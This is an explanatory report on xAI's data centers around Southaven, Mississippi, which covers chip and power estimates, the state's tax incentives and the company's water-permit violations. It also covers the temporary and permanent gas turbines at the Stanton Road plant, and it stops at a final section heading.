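# xAI's Southaven, Mississippi data centers and the MACROHARDRR building

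## The Southaven buildings and their place in xAI's Memphis cluster

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that also runs inside the social network X. To build and run Grok, the company operates a group of data centers south of Memphis, on both sides of the line between Tennessee and Mississippi. The Mississippi part lies in Southaven, a city in DeSoto County. It began in 2025 with a gas-fired power plant. It now also takes in a converted warehouse that xAI named MACROHARDRR, and two more data centers that were still going up in early November 2026.

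xAI merged into Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, and became SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), a Russian report from November, uses both newer names. SpaceX went public in June 2026. Musk keeps more than half the votes in electing directors, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended prospectus for the share sale. In Southaven the company mostly acts through a subsidiary, MZX Tech LLC, which applies for the permits.

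To train a model like Grok, software adjusts billions of numbers over a long computation until the model predicts text well. This work runs on graphics chips (GPUs). One chip would take too long, so companies split the work across many thousands of them, placed close together because they constantly exchange data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, says that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. After training, the same kind of chip runs the model to answer users' questions.

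Engineers usually measure the size of such a site by the electricity it draws. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). IT load is the electricity drawn by the computers alone, without cooling and other losses. To estimate a site's total at peak, Epoch AI multiplies IT load by about 1.2 for operators such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about the site. The same building can therefore be described as a 1.0 GW data center by IT load or a 1.4 GW one by total power, and this ambiguity affects everything xAI and Mississippi have claimed about the cluster's size.

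### The first four sites

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory of about 785,000 square feet at 3231 Paul Lowry Road in southwest Memphis. SpaceX told investors that it brought the first chips there online in 122 days, and they were running by September 2024. The building holds roughly 230,000 Nvidia chips of several types, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts its IT load at 340 MW.

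Colossus 2 began as one building of about a million square feet at 5420 Tulane Road, in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, close to the Mississippi state line. The address and size come from *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview, which dates the building to 2023. The first 110,000 chips there were running by October 2025. Musk now uses "Colossus 2" for the whole group of buildings around the border. Epoch AI uses the name in much the same way, because it counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are within roughly 10 kilometers of each other. Its figures for Colossus 2 therefore include buildings in Mississippi as well as the one on Tulane Road.

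MACROHARDRR, at 2400 Stateline Road in Southaven, was a GXO logistics warehouse until xAI bought it in late 2025. Cleanview puts its size at about 810,000 square feet, while Corder and Tyson (2026) put it at 800,000 in *xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven data center*. The Tulane Road building was already nicknamed "Macrohard", a play on Microsoft, so the new one is "Macroharder", spelled MACROHARDRR.

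The fourth site, the Stanton Road plant, generates electricity and has no AI chips. xAI bought the former Duke Energy power station site at 2875 Stanton Road South in Southaven and installed gas turbines there, many of them temporary (Gaffney, 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). Power lines carry the electricity to the data centers.

### The January announcement and the first computing

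Governor Tate Reeves presented the project in Southaven on January 8, 2026, when xAI had already bought the building and was refitting it. In *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026), the Mississippi governor's office put the investment at more than $20 billion, promised hundreds of permanent jobs, mentioned a state tax exemption, and expected the data center to start work in February. The office said the completed data center would bring xAI's computing power to "nearly 2 gigawatts", a figure that covers the entire cluster in both states. Musk's wording was "our Colossus training compute to ~2GW", and xAI's finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, also spoke of 2 gigawatts of computing power in the account Newsday carried.

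A February start at any scale looks unlikely. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which uses pictures to date the build-out, shows that work on the cooling array for the site's second building was only beginning on April 6, 2026. By June 15, Epoch AI judged that the site had enough cooling and power for the whole expansion SpaceX had described to investors, at least 220,000 more chips. Epoch AI numbers the buildings rather than naming them, but Building 2 is almost certainly MACROHARDRR, since Building 1 is Tulane Road and Building 3 had only half a roof in June.

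Large-scale computing in Southaven therefore most likely began between early April and mid-June 2026, one to four months behind the announcement. xAI could have switched on a few racks earlier with portable coolers. Epoch AI saw fans, chillers and turbines from above but not chips, so it is only inferred from that equipment and SpaceX's own plans that the chips were running by June.

### Macroharder, Minihard, Gun Range and Spam

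In a post on October 31, 2026, Musk gave chip counts for four buildings: 220,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for "Macroharder", "Minihard" and "Gun Range", and about 200,000 for "Spam".

Macroharder is almost certainly MACROHARDRR. The names sound alike, and Rozier (2026), in *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, once spells the Stateline Road building "MACROHARDERR". Macroharder's 220,000 GB300s also match the size of the expansion that Epoch AI saw completed in June. If the two are the same building, most of Macroharder's chips were already in place by October, and only the other three buildings were additions. Gerke, in *660.000 neue GPUs bis Jahresende*, nevertheless reports 660,000 new chips by year-end. That equals three buildings at 220,000 each, so Gerke probably counts Macroharder as new.

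Minihard is in Tennessee. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, places it in Memphis and puts its construction time at about five months. SemiAnalysis had told its clients on June 23 that a new building was under way at Colossus 2, so Minihard is probably the half-roofed building that Epoch AI calls Building 3.

The same analysts place Gun Range on newly purchased land just south of the state line. *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) describes a property that matches both the location and the name. It covers 51 acres at 8425 Tulane Road, directly across from the Stanton Road plant, and Southaven's police and firefighters used to train there. The city gave the land to MZX Tech in exchange for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city facilities. On September 1, 2026, the aldermen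 approved the design of a data center of roughly 660,000 square feet on the site. Charlie Hoots, the only alderman to vote against it, complained that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished".

Spam, also in Southaven, takes its name from the plant it will replace, which makes the canned meat. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, asked xAI, eight city officials and the state's environmental regulator to confirm the project, and none gave an answer. Musk then named Spam on X, writing that Gun Range was on course to be operational by the end of November and Spam in December.

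It remains unconfirmed whether Gun Range met its target date. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected construction to take about four months. It would have ended around New Year if it began with the aldermen's vote, or in November if it began in July, when state inspectors found ground already broken at a former city training site. Musk's target was therefore possible, but only because work had started well before the city approved the design.

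Harress writes that the Southaven development should eventually have six data centers. The whole cluster also has six named buildings (Colossus 1, Tulane Road, MACROHARDRR, Minihard, Gun Range and Spam), but only three of them are in Southaven.

### Does the cluster reach 2 gigawatts?

SpaceX's prospectus describes a cluster of 110,000 GB300 chips with 220 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI interprets as the power drawn by the servers. That works out to 2 kilowatts per chip.

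The three data centers that xAI owned in January have a combined IT load of 1.27 GW. MACROHARDRR's 220,000 chips draw 440 MW at 2 kilowatts each, and Epoch AI puts the Tulane Road building at 490 MW and Colossus 1 at 340 MW. Epoch AI's own estimates, 946 MW for Colossus 2 in its wider sense and 340 MW for Colossus 1, add up to 1.29 GW. Cooling and losses raise the total to between 1.5 and 1.8 GW.

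"Nearly 2 gigawatts" is roughly right for all the electricity the three sites need, if one takes the top of the range. But Musk, Armstrong and the governor's office all used the figure to describe computing, for which Epoch AI's estimate is about a third lower, at 1.29 GW. Epoch AI reckons that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and an error of that size would raise this one only to 1.8 GW.

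The announced spending suggests that xAI was not planning a much fuller MACROHARDRR in January. To bring the cluster to 2 GW of IT load, the warehouse would have to hold about 585,000 GB300s, more than two and a half times the number Musk later gave. Epoch AI's estimates put the cost of the June 2026 expansion at about $17 billion, close to the "more than $20 billion" in the announcement. At the same price per chip, 585,000 GB300s would have cost over $40 billion.

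Musk's four counts add up to 860,000 chips, or 1.72 GW for the servers and between 2.1 and 2.4 GW with cooling. The first three data centers have 1.29 GW of IT load. Of the buildings planned for the second half of 2026, a full Minihard would raise the cluster's total to about 1.7 GW, a full Gun Range would then raise it to about 2.2 GW, and Spam to nearly 2.6 GW. Taken literally, the January promise would be met with the fifth data center rather than the third.

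SpaceX publishes its own figure, "nameplate compute", which is the rated power draw of all the computing hardware installed across the company. The table shows it alongside Epoch AI's estimates for the two Memphis-area sites. The quarterly values come from SpaceX's prospectus, New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). The forecast comes from SpaceX's second-quarter earnings call (SpaceX, 2026).

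| Date | SpaceX, nameplate compute | Epoch AI, IT load of Colossus 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 0.8 GW | 0.58 GW |
| End of March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.83 GW |
| End of June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1.29 GW |
| End of September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 1.29 GW |
| Forecast | over 2 GW by the end of 2026 | 1.87 GW by February 2027 |

The two series converge until June, and the gap in September comes mostly from old satellite images. Epoch AI's ranking of November 6 still had Colossus 2 at 946 MW, but the latest image behind its profile of the site dates from June 23, before Minihard could have opened. SpaceX's figure rose by 0.3 GW over the summer, which equals about 150,000 GB300s and would fill two thirds of Minihard if all of them went there. Nearly nine months after the announcement, the company had not reached 2 GW anywhere by its own count, let alone around Memphis.

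SpaceX intends to build more electrical and cooling equipment than it has chips to use, according to New Project Media, so the extra equipment will not by itself add computing. Musk's target of 20 GW by the end of 2027 refers to that equipment, and when he stated the target he also doubted that the company would meet it.

### Who uses the chips

xAI built the cluster for Grok, and in May 2026 SpaceX told investors that it was training the next version, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. By then it had also begun to rent out capacity, in part to competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed that month to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing at both Colossus sites. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. In the second quarter a single unnamed customer, probably Anthropic, accounted for 19.5 percent of all SpaceX revenue, as reported in The Next Web's *Elon Musk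 said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026).

Some of Anthropic's work may well run in Mississippi. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, which has a little over 220,000 chips by Anthropic's count. The full contract covers roughly 325,000, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, so about 100,000 must be in the Colossus 2 group. The deal ramped up in May and June, as MACROHARDRR was filling. But those chips could equally be on Tulane Road, just north of the state line, and neither company has said which building they are in.

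Other users are even harder to tie to a particular site. Epoch AI lists Cursor, a maker of programming tools, as a user of Colossus 2. Measured AI reports that Google signed up in June for about 110,000 chips at $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, but does not name a site. The Mississippi governor's office mentioned a suite of xAI products for federal, state and local government in its January release but did not connect it with Southaven.

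### Construction without water permits

The speed of construction has already led to a state case against MZX Tech. Mississippi requires a permit before construction starts on a large site, to keep rain from washing debris and chemicals into streams and drinking water. MZX Tech applied for such permits in 2026. At a meeting on July 15, officials of the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) realized that the company had already begun work on about 30 acres. Inspectors confirmed this in Southaven the next day.

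Rozier describes what inspectors found at two properties. At the former city training facility next to Horn Lake Creek, apparently the Gun Range site, the company had not protected storm drains or done enough to control dust. At MACROHARDRR, inspectors saw no controls around the storm inlets and noted that work seemed to have started around the beginning of 2026, although the property's last construction stormwater permit had expired in 2023. On August 10, MDEQ sent two notices of violation and warned that both would carry the maximum penalty of $25,000 for each day construction continued without a permit.

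SpaceX, rather than MDEQ, made the total public, telling investors in an October 22 securities filing that the penalties could reach $6.1 million. The Daily Memphian's *SpaceX facing $6.1 million in penalties for potential environmental violations* counts three Southaven sites, one more than Rozier describes. Neither SpaceX nor MDEQ has explained the sum. At $25,000 a day, it equals 244 days of violations, which could mean eight months at one site or less time at several. MACROHARDRR alone would nearly account for it, since 244 days from January 1 runs to the start of September. MDEQ would not tell Rozier whether the amount was right, citing its policy on pending cases.

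xAI has not publicly disputed the findings. In the October filing SpaceX wrote that it was cooperating with MDEQ and wanted to settle everything in "a single agreed order". The two sides were still negotiating in late October, as Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues*, reported, so the $6.1 million is the company's estimate of what it might have to pay, not a fine that the state has imposed.

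## What Mississippi and its local governments gave, and what they were promised

Mississippi exempted xAI's Southaven subsidiary, MZX Tech, from state sales, income and franchise taxes for ten years. DeSoto County and Southaven agreed to accept a reduced payment in place of property tax. In return, officials promised residents hundreds of permanent jobs and tens of millions of dollars a year in local revenue. The state has published no estimate of the cost, but by a rough calculation the sales tax exemption alone is worth around $1 billion, far more than the $6.1 million xAI may owe for building without water permits.

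### The state's Data Center Incentive

The state exemption comes from a standing program, the Data Center Incentive. The Mississippi Development Authority, the state's economic development agency, decides which companies qualify. A company must invest at least $20 million in Mississippi and create at least 20 new full-time jobs with an average salary of at least 125 percent of the state average (FindLaw, *Mississippi Code Title 57. Planning, Research and Development § 57-113-21*, 2025). The state average is about $49,700 (Lin, *What incentives are available to data centers in Mississippi?*, 2026), so the new jobs must pay an average of at least about $62,000. xAI's announced investment is a thousand times the minimum, but the job requirement does not rise with the investment.

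A certified company is exempt from:

- sales tax, and the matching use tax on goods from out of state, on materials and equipment for building or expanding the data center
- the same taxes on replacement hardware and software
- state income tax on what the certified company earns
- franchise tax, which Mississippi charges on the capital a company employs there

The exemption lasts ten years from certification, under *Miss. Code § 57-113-25*. The company must sign a performance agreement that lets the state take back some or all of the waived taxes if the company misses its commitments. It cannot transfer the exemption to another business without the authority's approval.

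The Mississippi Development Authority's *Board Meeting Agenda* (2025) for December 9, 2025, listed MZX Tech's certification. The authority approved the performance agreement on December 30, according to its *Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that day. The exemption should therefore run until about December 2035, and it will also cover chips that MZX Tech replaces before then.

The governor's office mentioned only the sales and use tax exemption when it announced the project in January. The Associated Press' *Elon Musk's xAI to build $20 billion data center in Mississippi* reported that the company would be exempt from income and franchise taxes too. Legislators created the program in 2010 and set its present terms in 2019, although the article dates the incentives to 2024. Before the 2019 law, a company had to invest $50 million and create 50 jobs at 150 percent of the average wage to qualify.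 That law also introduced the ten-year limit, as the Sales Tax Institute's *Mississippi Amends and Creates Data Center Exemptions* explains, and widened a separate exemption for the electricity and fuel that data centers buy. The energy exemption could be valuable to a company that burns gas to make its own power, but it is unclear whether MZX Tech uses it.

The Mississippi Development Authority had already approved up to $600 million in industrial revenue bonds for MZX Tech to acquire, build and equip the power plant in DeSoto County, according to its *Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) headed November 12. The buyer of the bonds was X.AI, LLC, so xAI was in effect lending money to its own subsidiary. It probably did this for a tax break. Companies that finance a project through the Mississippi Business Finance Corporation, which handled these bonds, can get a sales and use tax exemption, according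 to Holmes County's *Info Processing Tax Incentives*. On $600 million of purchases, the exemption would save at most $42 million at the state's general rate of 7 percent.

### What the sales tax exemption could cost

The Associated Press asked the authority in January how much revenue the state would give up and got no immediate answer. The calculation here is therefore an illustration. Suppose xAI spends $15 billion of the $20 billion on chips and other exempt equipment, and the rest on things like land, the warehouse and labor. At 7 percent, the state waives $1.05 billion. The answer depends heavily on the share that goes to equipment:

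| Share of $20 billion spent on exempt equipment | Exempt purchases | Sales tax waived at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $10 billion | $700 million |
| 75 percent | $15 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 90 percent | $18 billion | $1.26 billion |

The lower two rows are more realistic, because servers are usually the most expensive equipment in a data center. The sums exclude replacement servers and the two newer Southaven buildings, Gun Range and Spam. Operators replace servers every few years, so a second set of chips before 2035 could add a similar amount. Gun Range and Spam should together hold nearly twice as many chips as MACROHARDRR, so the total would almost triple if the authority certifies them as expansions and prices stay the same. The income tax exemption is harder to value, because it depends on how much profit SpaceX assigns to MZX Tech.

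According to Fortune (2026), Sherwood News made the same kind of estimate for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. It multiplied about $35 billion of chips by a combined state and local rate of 9.56 percent and got about $3.3 billion.

### The property tax agreement and the revenue forecast

Mississippi lets counties and cities accept a "fee in lieu" of property tax from companies that invest at least $60 million. The fee must normally be at least a third of the ordinary tax, including school taxes, under the law as FindLaw (2025) reproduces it. The minimum was a tenth for projects that also qualified for another specific exemption and had agreements signed before July 2026. An agreement can last 30 years, but no piece of property can get the discount for more than ten years.

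That ten-year cap limits the tax discount much less for chips than for buildings. A warehouse goes back to full tax after a decade, but a server may have been replaced by then, and the replacement starts a new ten-year period. A 30-year agreement could therefore discount nearly all of the computing equipment for all 30 years.

The authority approved the agreement between MZX Tech, DeSoto County and Southaven on December 30, 2025. The minutes name the parties but leave out the agreement's rate and length and the dates of the local votes. Under state law, the authority approves last, so the county supervisors and Southaven's aldermen had probably voted by then. Madison County, where Amazon is building, is the only county in Mississippi that publishes its estimated fee payments, according to Lin.

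In early January 2026, Southaven Mayor Darren Musselwhite told residents that xAI would bring DeSoto County $60 million a year by 2028, with $20 million of it going to the city's general fund, according to DeSoto County News' *Residents present petition against xAI to Southaven aldermen*. Musselwhite had proposed $83.3 million in general fund spending for fiscal 2026 (DeSoto County News, *Southaven Mayor Presents FY26 Budget Proposal*), so the city's share would equal about a quarter of that budget.

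The mayor's $60 million figure very likely includes the schools' money, based on local tax rates. Mississippi counties and cities set property tax in mills, and one mill is $1 for every $1,000 of assessed value. The county, its schools and the community college together charge 80.74 mills, according to DeSoto County News, and Musselwhite proposed 40.45 for the city. The city's rate is about a third of the total, which matches its $20 million share of the $60 million. If the rest is also divided by tax rate, about $17 million would go to the county government and $23 million to the schools and college.

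The forecast also allows a rough estimate of the secret rate. Mississippi taxes business property on 15 percent of its value, so the full tax in Southaven is about 1.8 percent of the property's value. If xAI pays a third of that, $60 million a year implies property worth about $10 billion, which is plausible for a $20 billion project made up mostly of chips, since they lose value quickly. If it pays a tenth, the property would have to be worth $33 billion, far more than xAI had announced. A fee of about a third fits best, though a somewhat higher one is possible. At a third, local governments would collect $60 million a year and forgo another $120 million.

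No figure for actual payments in Mississippi has been published yet, so Musselwhite's forecast remains untested, but xAI's payments in Tennessee show that data centers like these can bring local governments substantial revenue. xAI paid Shelby County $12.5 million in property tax in February 2026, and the county projected almost $28 million once the second Memphis data center was on the tax rolls, according to The Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double*. By November, the company's payments were helping to put the city of Memphis ahead of budget, according to the same newspaper's *SpaceX tax revenue helps keep Memphis ahead of budget*, although the city's finance chief, Art Davis, cautioned that this was not yet a trend.

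Southaven has also benefited outside the tax system. An xAI subsidiary is paying for $3.46 million of improvements to State Line Road, and the September land swap brought the city $40 million for new facilities. Even Charlie Hoots, the alderman who voted against the data center planned for that land, told Strebig the swap was an offer "the city couldn't really refuse".

### Hundreds of jobs, or one hundred

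The Mississippi governor's office promised "hundreds of permanent jobs throughout DeSoto County." Governor Reeves also predicted thousands of indirect and subcontracting jobs, according to SuperTalk. In November 2026, Harress gave a much lower figure of 100 jobs for a development of six data centers.

The lower number, 100 jobs, is not new and does not necessarily mean that a promise was broken. Harress links it to a Mississippi Today article dated January 8, the day of the announcement. At that time xAI had made public only one data center in Southaven, so the 100 jobs may have been an estimate for MACROHARDRR alone. Neither the state nor the company has published a count of the permanent jobs filled so far.

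The statute requires xAI to create only 20 jobs. Its performance agreement may require more, but the terms are not public. If xAI created 100 permanent jobs and bought $15 billion of exempt equipment, the state would waive about $10.5 million in sales tax per job. With 300 jobs, a low estimate of what "hundreds" means, the figure would be about $3.5 million.

Amazon had to promise far more to get the package that legislators passed for it in 2024, which requires a company to invest at least $10 billion and create 1,000 jobs. Amazon also got more, since its sales tax exemption on equipment is permanent. The state economist's office published a forecast that the project would bring in $41.3 million in state revenue during construction and $153.7 million over the first 15 years of operation.

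Bill Cork, who heads the development authority, told Corder and Tyson that xAI had asked for no special tax treatment and was using "the same incentives" as other data centers. That is a fair answer to suspicions of favoritism, but it also means that the largest private investment in the state's history has to meet the same statutory minimums as a $20 million data center. Kasia Tarczynska, an analyst at Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that studies business subsidies, told Lin that legislators had designed the program for "an industry that doesn't exist anymore".

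### Whether the deal is good value

Supporters point mostly to revenue. Reeves stressed the record size of the investment and said its taxes would help pay for schools, police and infrastructure. Musselwhite said the money could improve Southaven's parks and let the city hire police without federal grants. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argues that data centers generate far more economic activity than their exemptions cost. A PwC report for the coalition put the direct state and local tax contribution of Mississippi's data centers at $141 million in 2024. That figure covers only taxes paid, so it cannot show whether they exceeded the taxes waived.

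How much revenue the exemptions cost Mississippi depends on whether xAI would have built in Southaven anyway. The development authority says exemptions cost the state nothing it would otherwise have had, because a company that located elsewhere would have paid Mississippi no tax. Tarczynska replies that officials often subsidize projects that would have happened regardless. Georgia's state auditors estimated in 2025 that 70 percent of the data centers there would have been built without the sales tax exemption, which cost Georgia $474.2 million that fiscal year. They also credited the exemption with more than $1.2 billion of value added to the economy, but the state collects only part of that output.

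Georgia's average is a poor guide to Southaven. xAI already owned a power plant in the city and a large data center just across the state line, so it had strong reasons to stay nearby. Reeves thought the "major incentive" was that Mississippi is open for business, and Musk praised the state's speed. All this suggests that taxes were not the main attraction. But xAI could have stayed nearby without staying in Mississippi. It put its next building, Minihard, on the Tennessee side, and 38 states offer data centers some sales tax exemption on computing equipment. A tax bill of around $1 billion on a single warehouse could easily have led xAI to put MACROHARDRR in Tennessee too. Mississippi probably needed to offer something, but it may not have had to waive income and franchise taxes as well.

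Supporters also point out that xAI is reusing old sites. In August 2025 Musselwhite welcomed the company's plan for the long-vacant Duke Energy plant, according to DeSoto County News' *Musselwhite comments on xAI expanding operations to Southaven* (2025). People who live near the plant have to live with noise and pollution. Shannon Samsa, who founded the Safe and Sound Coalition, told the aldermen, "Not all money is good money," and brought them a petition with more than 700 signatures.

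Critics also object to how long the tax breaks last. The Center for Economic Accountability, an advocacy group, named the Compass data center in Meridian, Mississippi, the worst economic development deal of the year, partly because of the length of its tax breaks. Compass uses the same state program as xAI. The ten-year limit offers some protection, and state senator Josh Harkins has said that Mississippi's constitution allows nothing longer. But the Clarke County Tribune reported that a 2025 Senate bill proposed up to two ten-year extensions of the sales tax exemption for data centers that expand. In July 2026, Lin still described the standard term as ten years.

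In response to concerns about secrecy, the authority says that it reviews each company every year, that the state auditor has jurisdiction, and that it can recover taxes if a company breaks its agreement. Despite these safeguards, residents cannot check whether xAI is keeping its commitments, because they have never seen them. Madison County has been more open about its agreement with Amazon. It expects about $28 million from the company in 2027, and Amazon will pay a higher fee unless it creates 700 jobs by 2036, keeps them for five years, and invests $10 billion by 2030. No other county in Mississippi ties its fee to targets like these, so DeSoto County's payments from xAI do not depend on how many people the company hires.

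## How the Stanton Road gas plant powers the data centers

xAI runs the data centers at the state line largely on gas that it burns itself at the former Duke Energy site on Stanton Road. State records in the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *enSearch Online* go back to 2000 for this site, and they show that MDEQ revoked its last operating permit in 2010. MZX Tech bought the property in July 2025, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter that the civil rights organization sent to xAI before going to court.

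A pipeline brings natural gas to the plant. Each turbine burns it with compressed air, and the resulting hot gas spins a shaft that drives a generator. All the turbines at Stanton Road, temporary and permanent, are simple-cycle, meaning they vent their leftover heat through a stack. A combined-cycle plant would use that heat to make steam and get more electricity from the same gas, but it takes longer to build. Power lines carry the electricity north to the Tulane Road building in Memphis and to the company's buildings in Southaven.

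### Why xAI did not wait for the grid

According to Gaffney, the grid could not deliver enough power on xAI's timeline. Gaffney cites a Cleanview estimate that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a year's wait for grid power at MACROHARDRR, whose chips draw about 440 MW, would cost roughly $5 billion in revenue.

The grid can supply some of a data center's power given time, as it did at Colossus 1. xAI first ran that site on turbines without permits, but by the end of summer 2025 it was using power from the Tennessee Valley Authority together with permitted turbines. For Tulane Road, the Memphis utility said in May 2025 that it had discussed options of up to 1.1 GW with xAI but had not received a final request. It is unclear how much grid power the buildings at the state line now receive.

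xAI has also installed Tesla's Megapack batteries at Colossus 1. Batteries can absorb the sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start or stop together, and they can bridge a short outage. They cannot make up for a lasting shortage, because something else has to charge them.

Supplying its own power also lets xAI argue that it is not raising other people's bills. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, spoke at the White House in March 2026, when AI companies signed a pledge that households would not pay more for utilities because of data centers. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, replied in a letter to Musk that any savings from off-grid turbines came "at great cost" to the health of people nearby.

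### From 18 temporary turbines to 69

xAI told MDEQ on July 25, 2025, that it wanted to run portable turbines until it had a permit for permanent ones. MDEQ agreed four days later. In the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), the conditions were that each turbine stay on its trailer and remain at the site for less than twelve months. The agency put no cap on the number of turbines until July 2026.

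In August 2025 xAI's consultant told MDEQ that the plan was for 16 turbines, but there were 18 by the end of that month. MDEQ counted 27 on December 18, according to News From The States. The NAACP cited 33 when it asked a federal court for an emergency order (Earthjustice, *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*). MDEQ then reported 46 (Rozier, *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*). Stanciuc (2026) reported 59, based on regulators' emails, in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*.

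The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which MDEQ and MZX Tech concluded on July 30, lists all 69 turbines with the date xAI added each one. It therefore allows a check on the earlier counts:

| Date | Reported count | Who gave it | Count from the dates in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2025 | 18 | xAI's consultant | 18 |
| December 18, 2025 | 27 | MDEQ | 26 |
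| Early May 2026 | 33 | NAACP | at least 45 |
| May 6, 2026 | 46 | MDEQ | 54 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 60 | Court exhibits, cited by Pallone | 60 |
| July 14, 2026 | 59 | Regulators' emails, cited by Stanciuc | 67 |
| July 30, 2026 | 69 | MDEQ and MZX Tech | 69 |

The turbine counts differ mostly because some were out of date. MDEQ got its numbers from the company, and it told Rozier that xAI was not required to report new temporary turbines. The agency learned of the spring additions only in the first week of May. By then the NAACP's figure of 33 was about six weeks old, since it matches the dates in the order only for March 25 and 26. Stanciuc's count of 59 was correct for only one day in June.

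The company's own figures also conflicted. On September 6, 2025, its consultant described a plan for 17 turbines when 18 were already at the site. The consultant first put the capacity of those 18 at 400.5 MW and later at 354 MW. Some of the discrepancy may reflect the difference between a turbine's rated capacity and what it can produce in local weather. The order lists these two values in separate columns.

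Some turbines on the site may be idle at any given time, and thermal images are good evidence of which ones are running when the images are taken. Steve Jones, working with the group SouthWings, flew over the site with a thermal camera on October 31, 2025, and found that at least 9 of the 18 stacks were hot. The following February, Simon (2026) published thermal drone images in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* for the news outlet Floodlight and concluded that xAI was still running turbines without permits. Thermal images cannot measure how much of any pollutant a stack emitted or show how often a turbine runs over a year.

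### The agreement to remove them

Under the July order, xAI can add no more mobile turbines at Stanton Road, and every one on the list must stop running by a fixed date. The capacities in this table are sums of the ratings in the order:

| Shutdown deadline | Turbines | Capacity | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18–28, 2026 | 11 | 290 MW | 58 turbines, 1,486 MW |
| December 17–31, 2026 | 16 | 286 MW | 42 turbines, 1,200 MW |
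| March–April 2027 | 18 | 505 MW | 24 turbines, 695 MW |
| May–June 2027 | 15 | 425 MW | 9 turbines, 270 MW |
| July 8–14, 2027 | 9 | 270 MW | none |

MDEQ let 13 temporary turbines stay past their original twelve months because supply problems had delayed some of the permanent ones. Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that three of them can run five months longer than first allowed. When Rozier asked why MDEQ had granted the extension, the agency would not add to what was in the order.

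All 13 are SMT-130s made by Solar, and they have the best pollution controls of the temporary turbines. Their exhaust passes over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water (selective catalytic reduction), and a second catalyst reduces carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds. One more SMT-130 has the same equipment. xAI runs the other 55 turbines with water injection, which cools the flame so that fewer nitrogen oxides form. The consultant gave MDEQ a rate of 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides for the TM2500, the most common of the water-injected models. xAI's permit application used 2 parts per million for Solar turbines with the catalyst.

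The order nevertheless retires all 14 of these cleaner turbines by the end of 2026, before most of the others. From January 2027, the 42 still allowed to run will all rely on water injection unless xAI upgrades them. SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026) says the company is investing to equip all its mobile turbines with advanced controls, including catalysts, but gives no date.

The company says it has met the first deadline. Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, reports its announcement that it had "successfully powered down" 11 turbines. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, described them as removed, although the order required only that they stop running by the deadline. The next deadline is December 17, so xAI could still run 58 temporary turbines in early December and be on schedule.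 It must send MDEQ a list of deactivated turbines every two weeks. A turbine that breaks the conditions loses its mobile status and needs a permit.

### The 41 permanent turbines and the eight jet engines

The permanent plant will have 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW, an average of about 29 MW each. Mississippi approved them in March 2026, and the state's Permit Board upheld that decision in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). MDEQ and MZX Tech describe the permit's emission limits as the strictest for turbines of this kind at a major source of pollution.

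On July 30 the company described the plant as still under construction. The best evidence of its progress since then is Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*, published on November 3. These eight are very probably among the 41, because Tom's Hardware reports that they have state permits, which none of the temporary turbines had, and because xAI had agreed not to bring in more mobile turbines after July 15. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, has challenged both the state's approval of the eight and the permit for the 41.

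The eight turbines, like the TM2500s and Mitsubishi FT8s in the temporary fleet, use cores derived from aircraft engines. They add about 235 MW if they are of average size. More permanent turbines may be operating, since xAI has not published a count.

The permits for eight of the plant's turbines set a limit for volatile organic compounds that is 25 percent higher, presumably than the limit for the other turbines. These compounds include formaldehyde, and they react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight to form smog. The eight turbines' actual emissions depend on the catalysts and on how many hours the turbines run.

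### What replaces 1,775 megawatts

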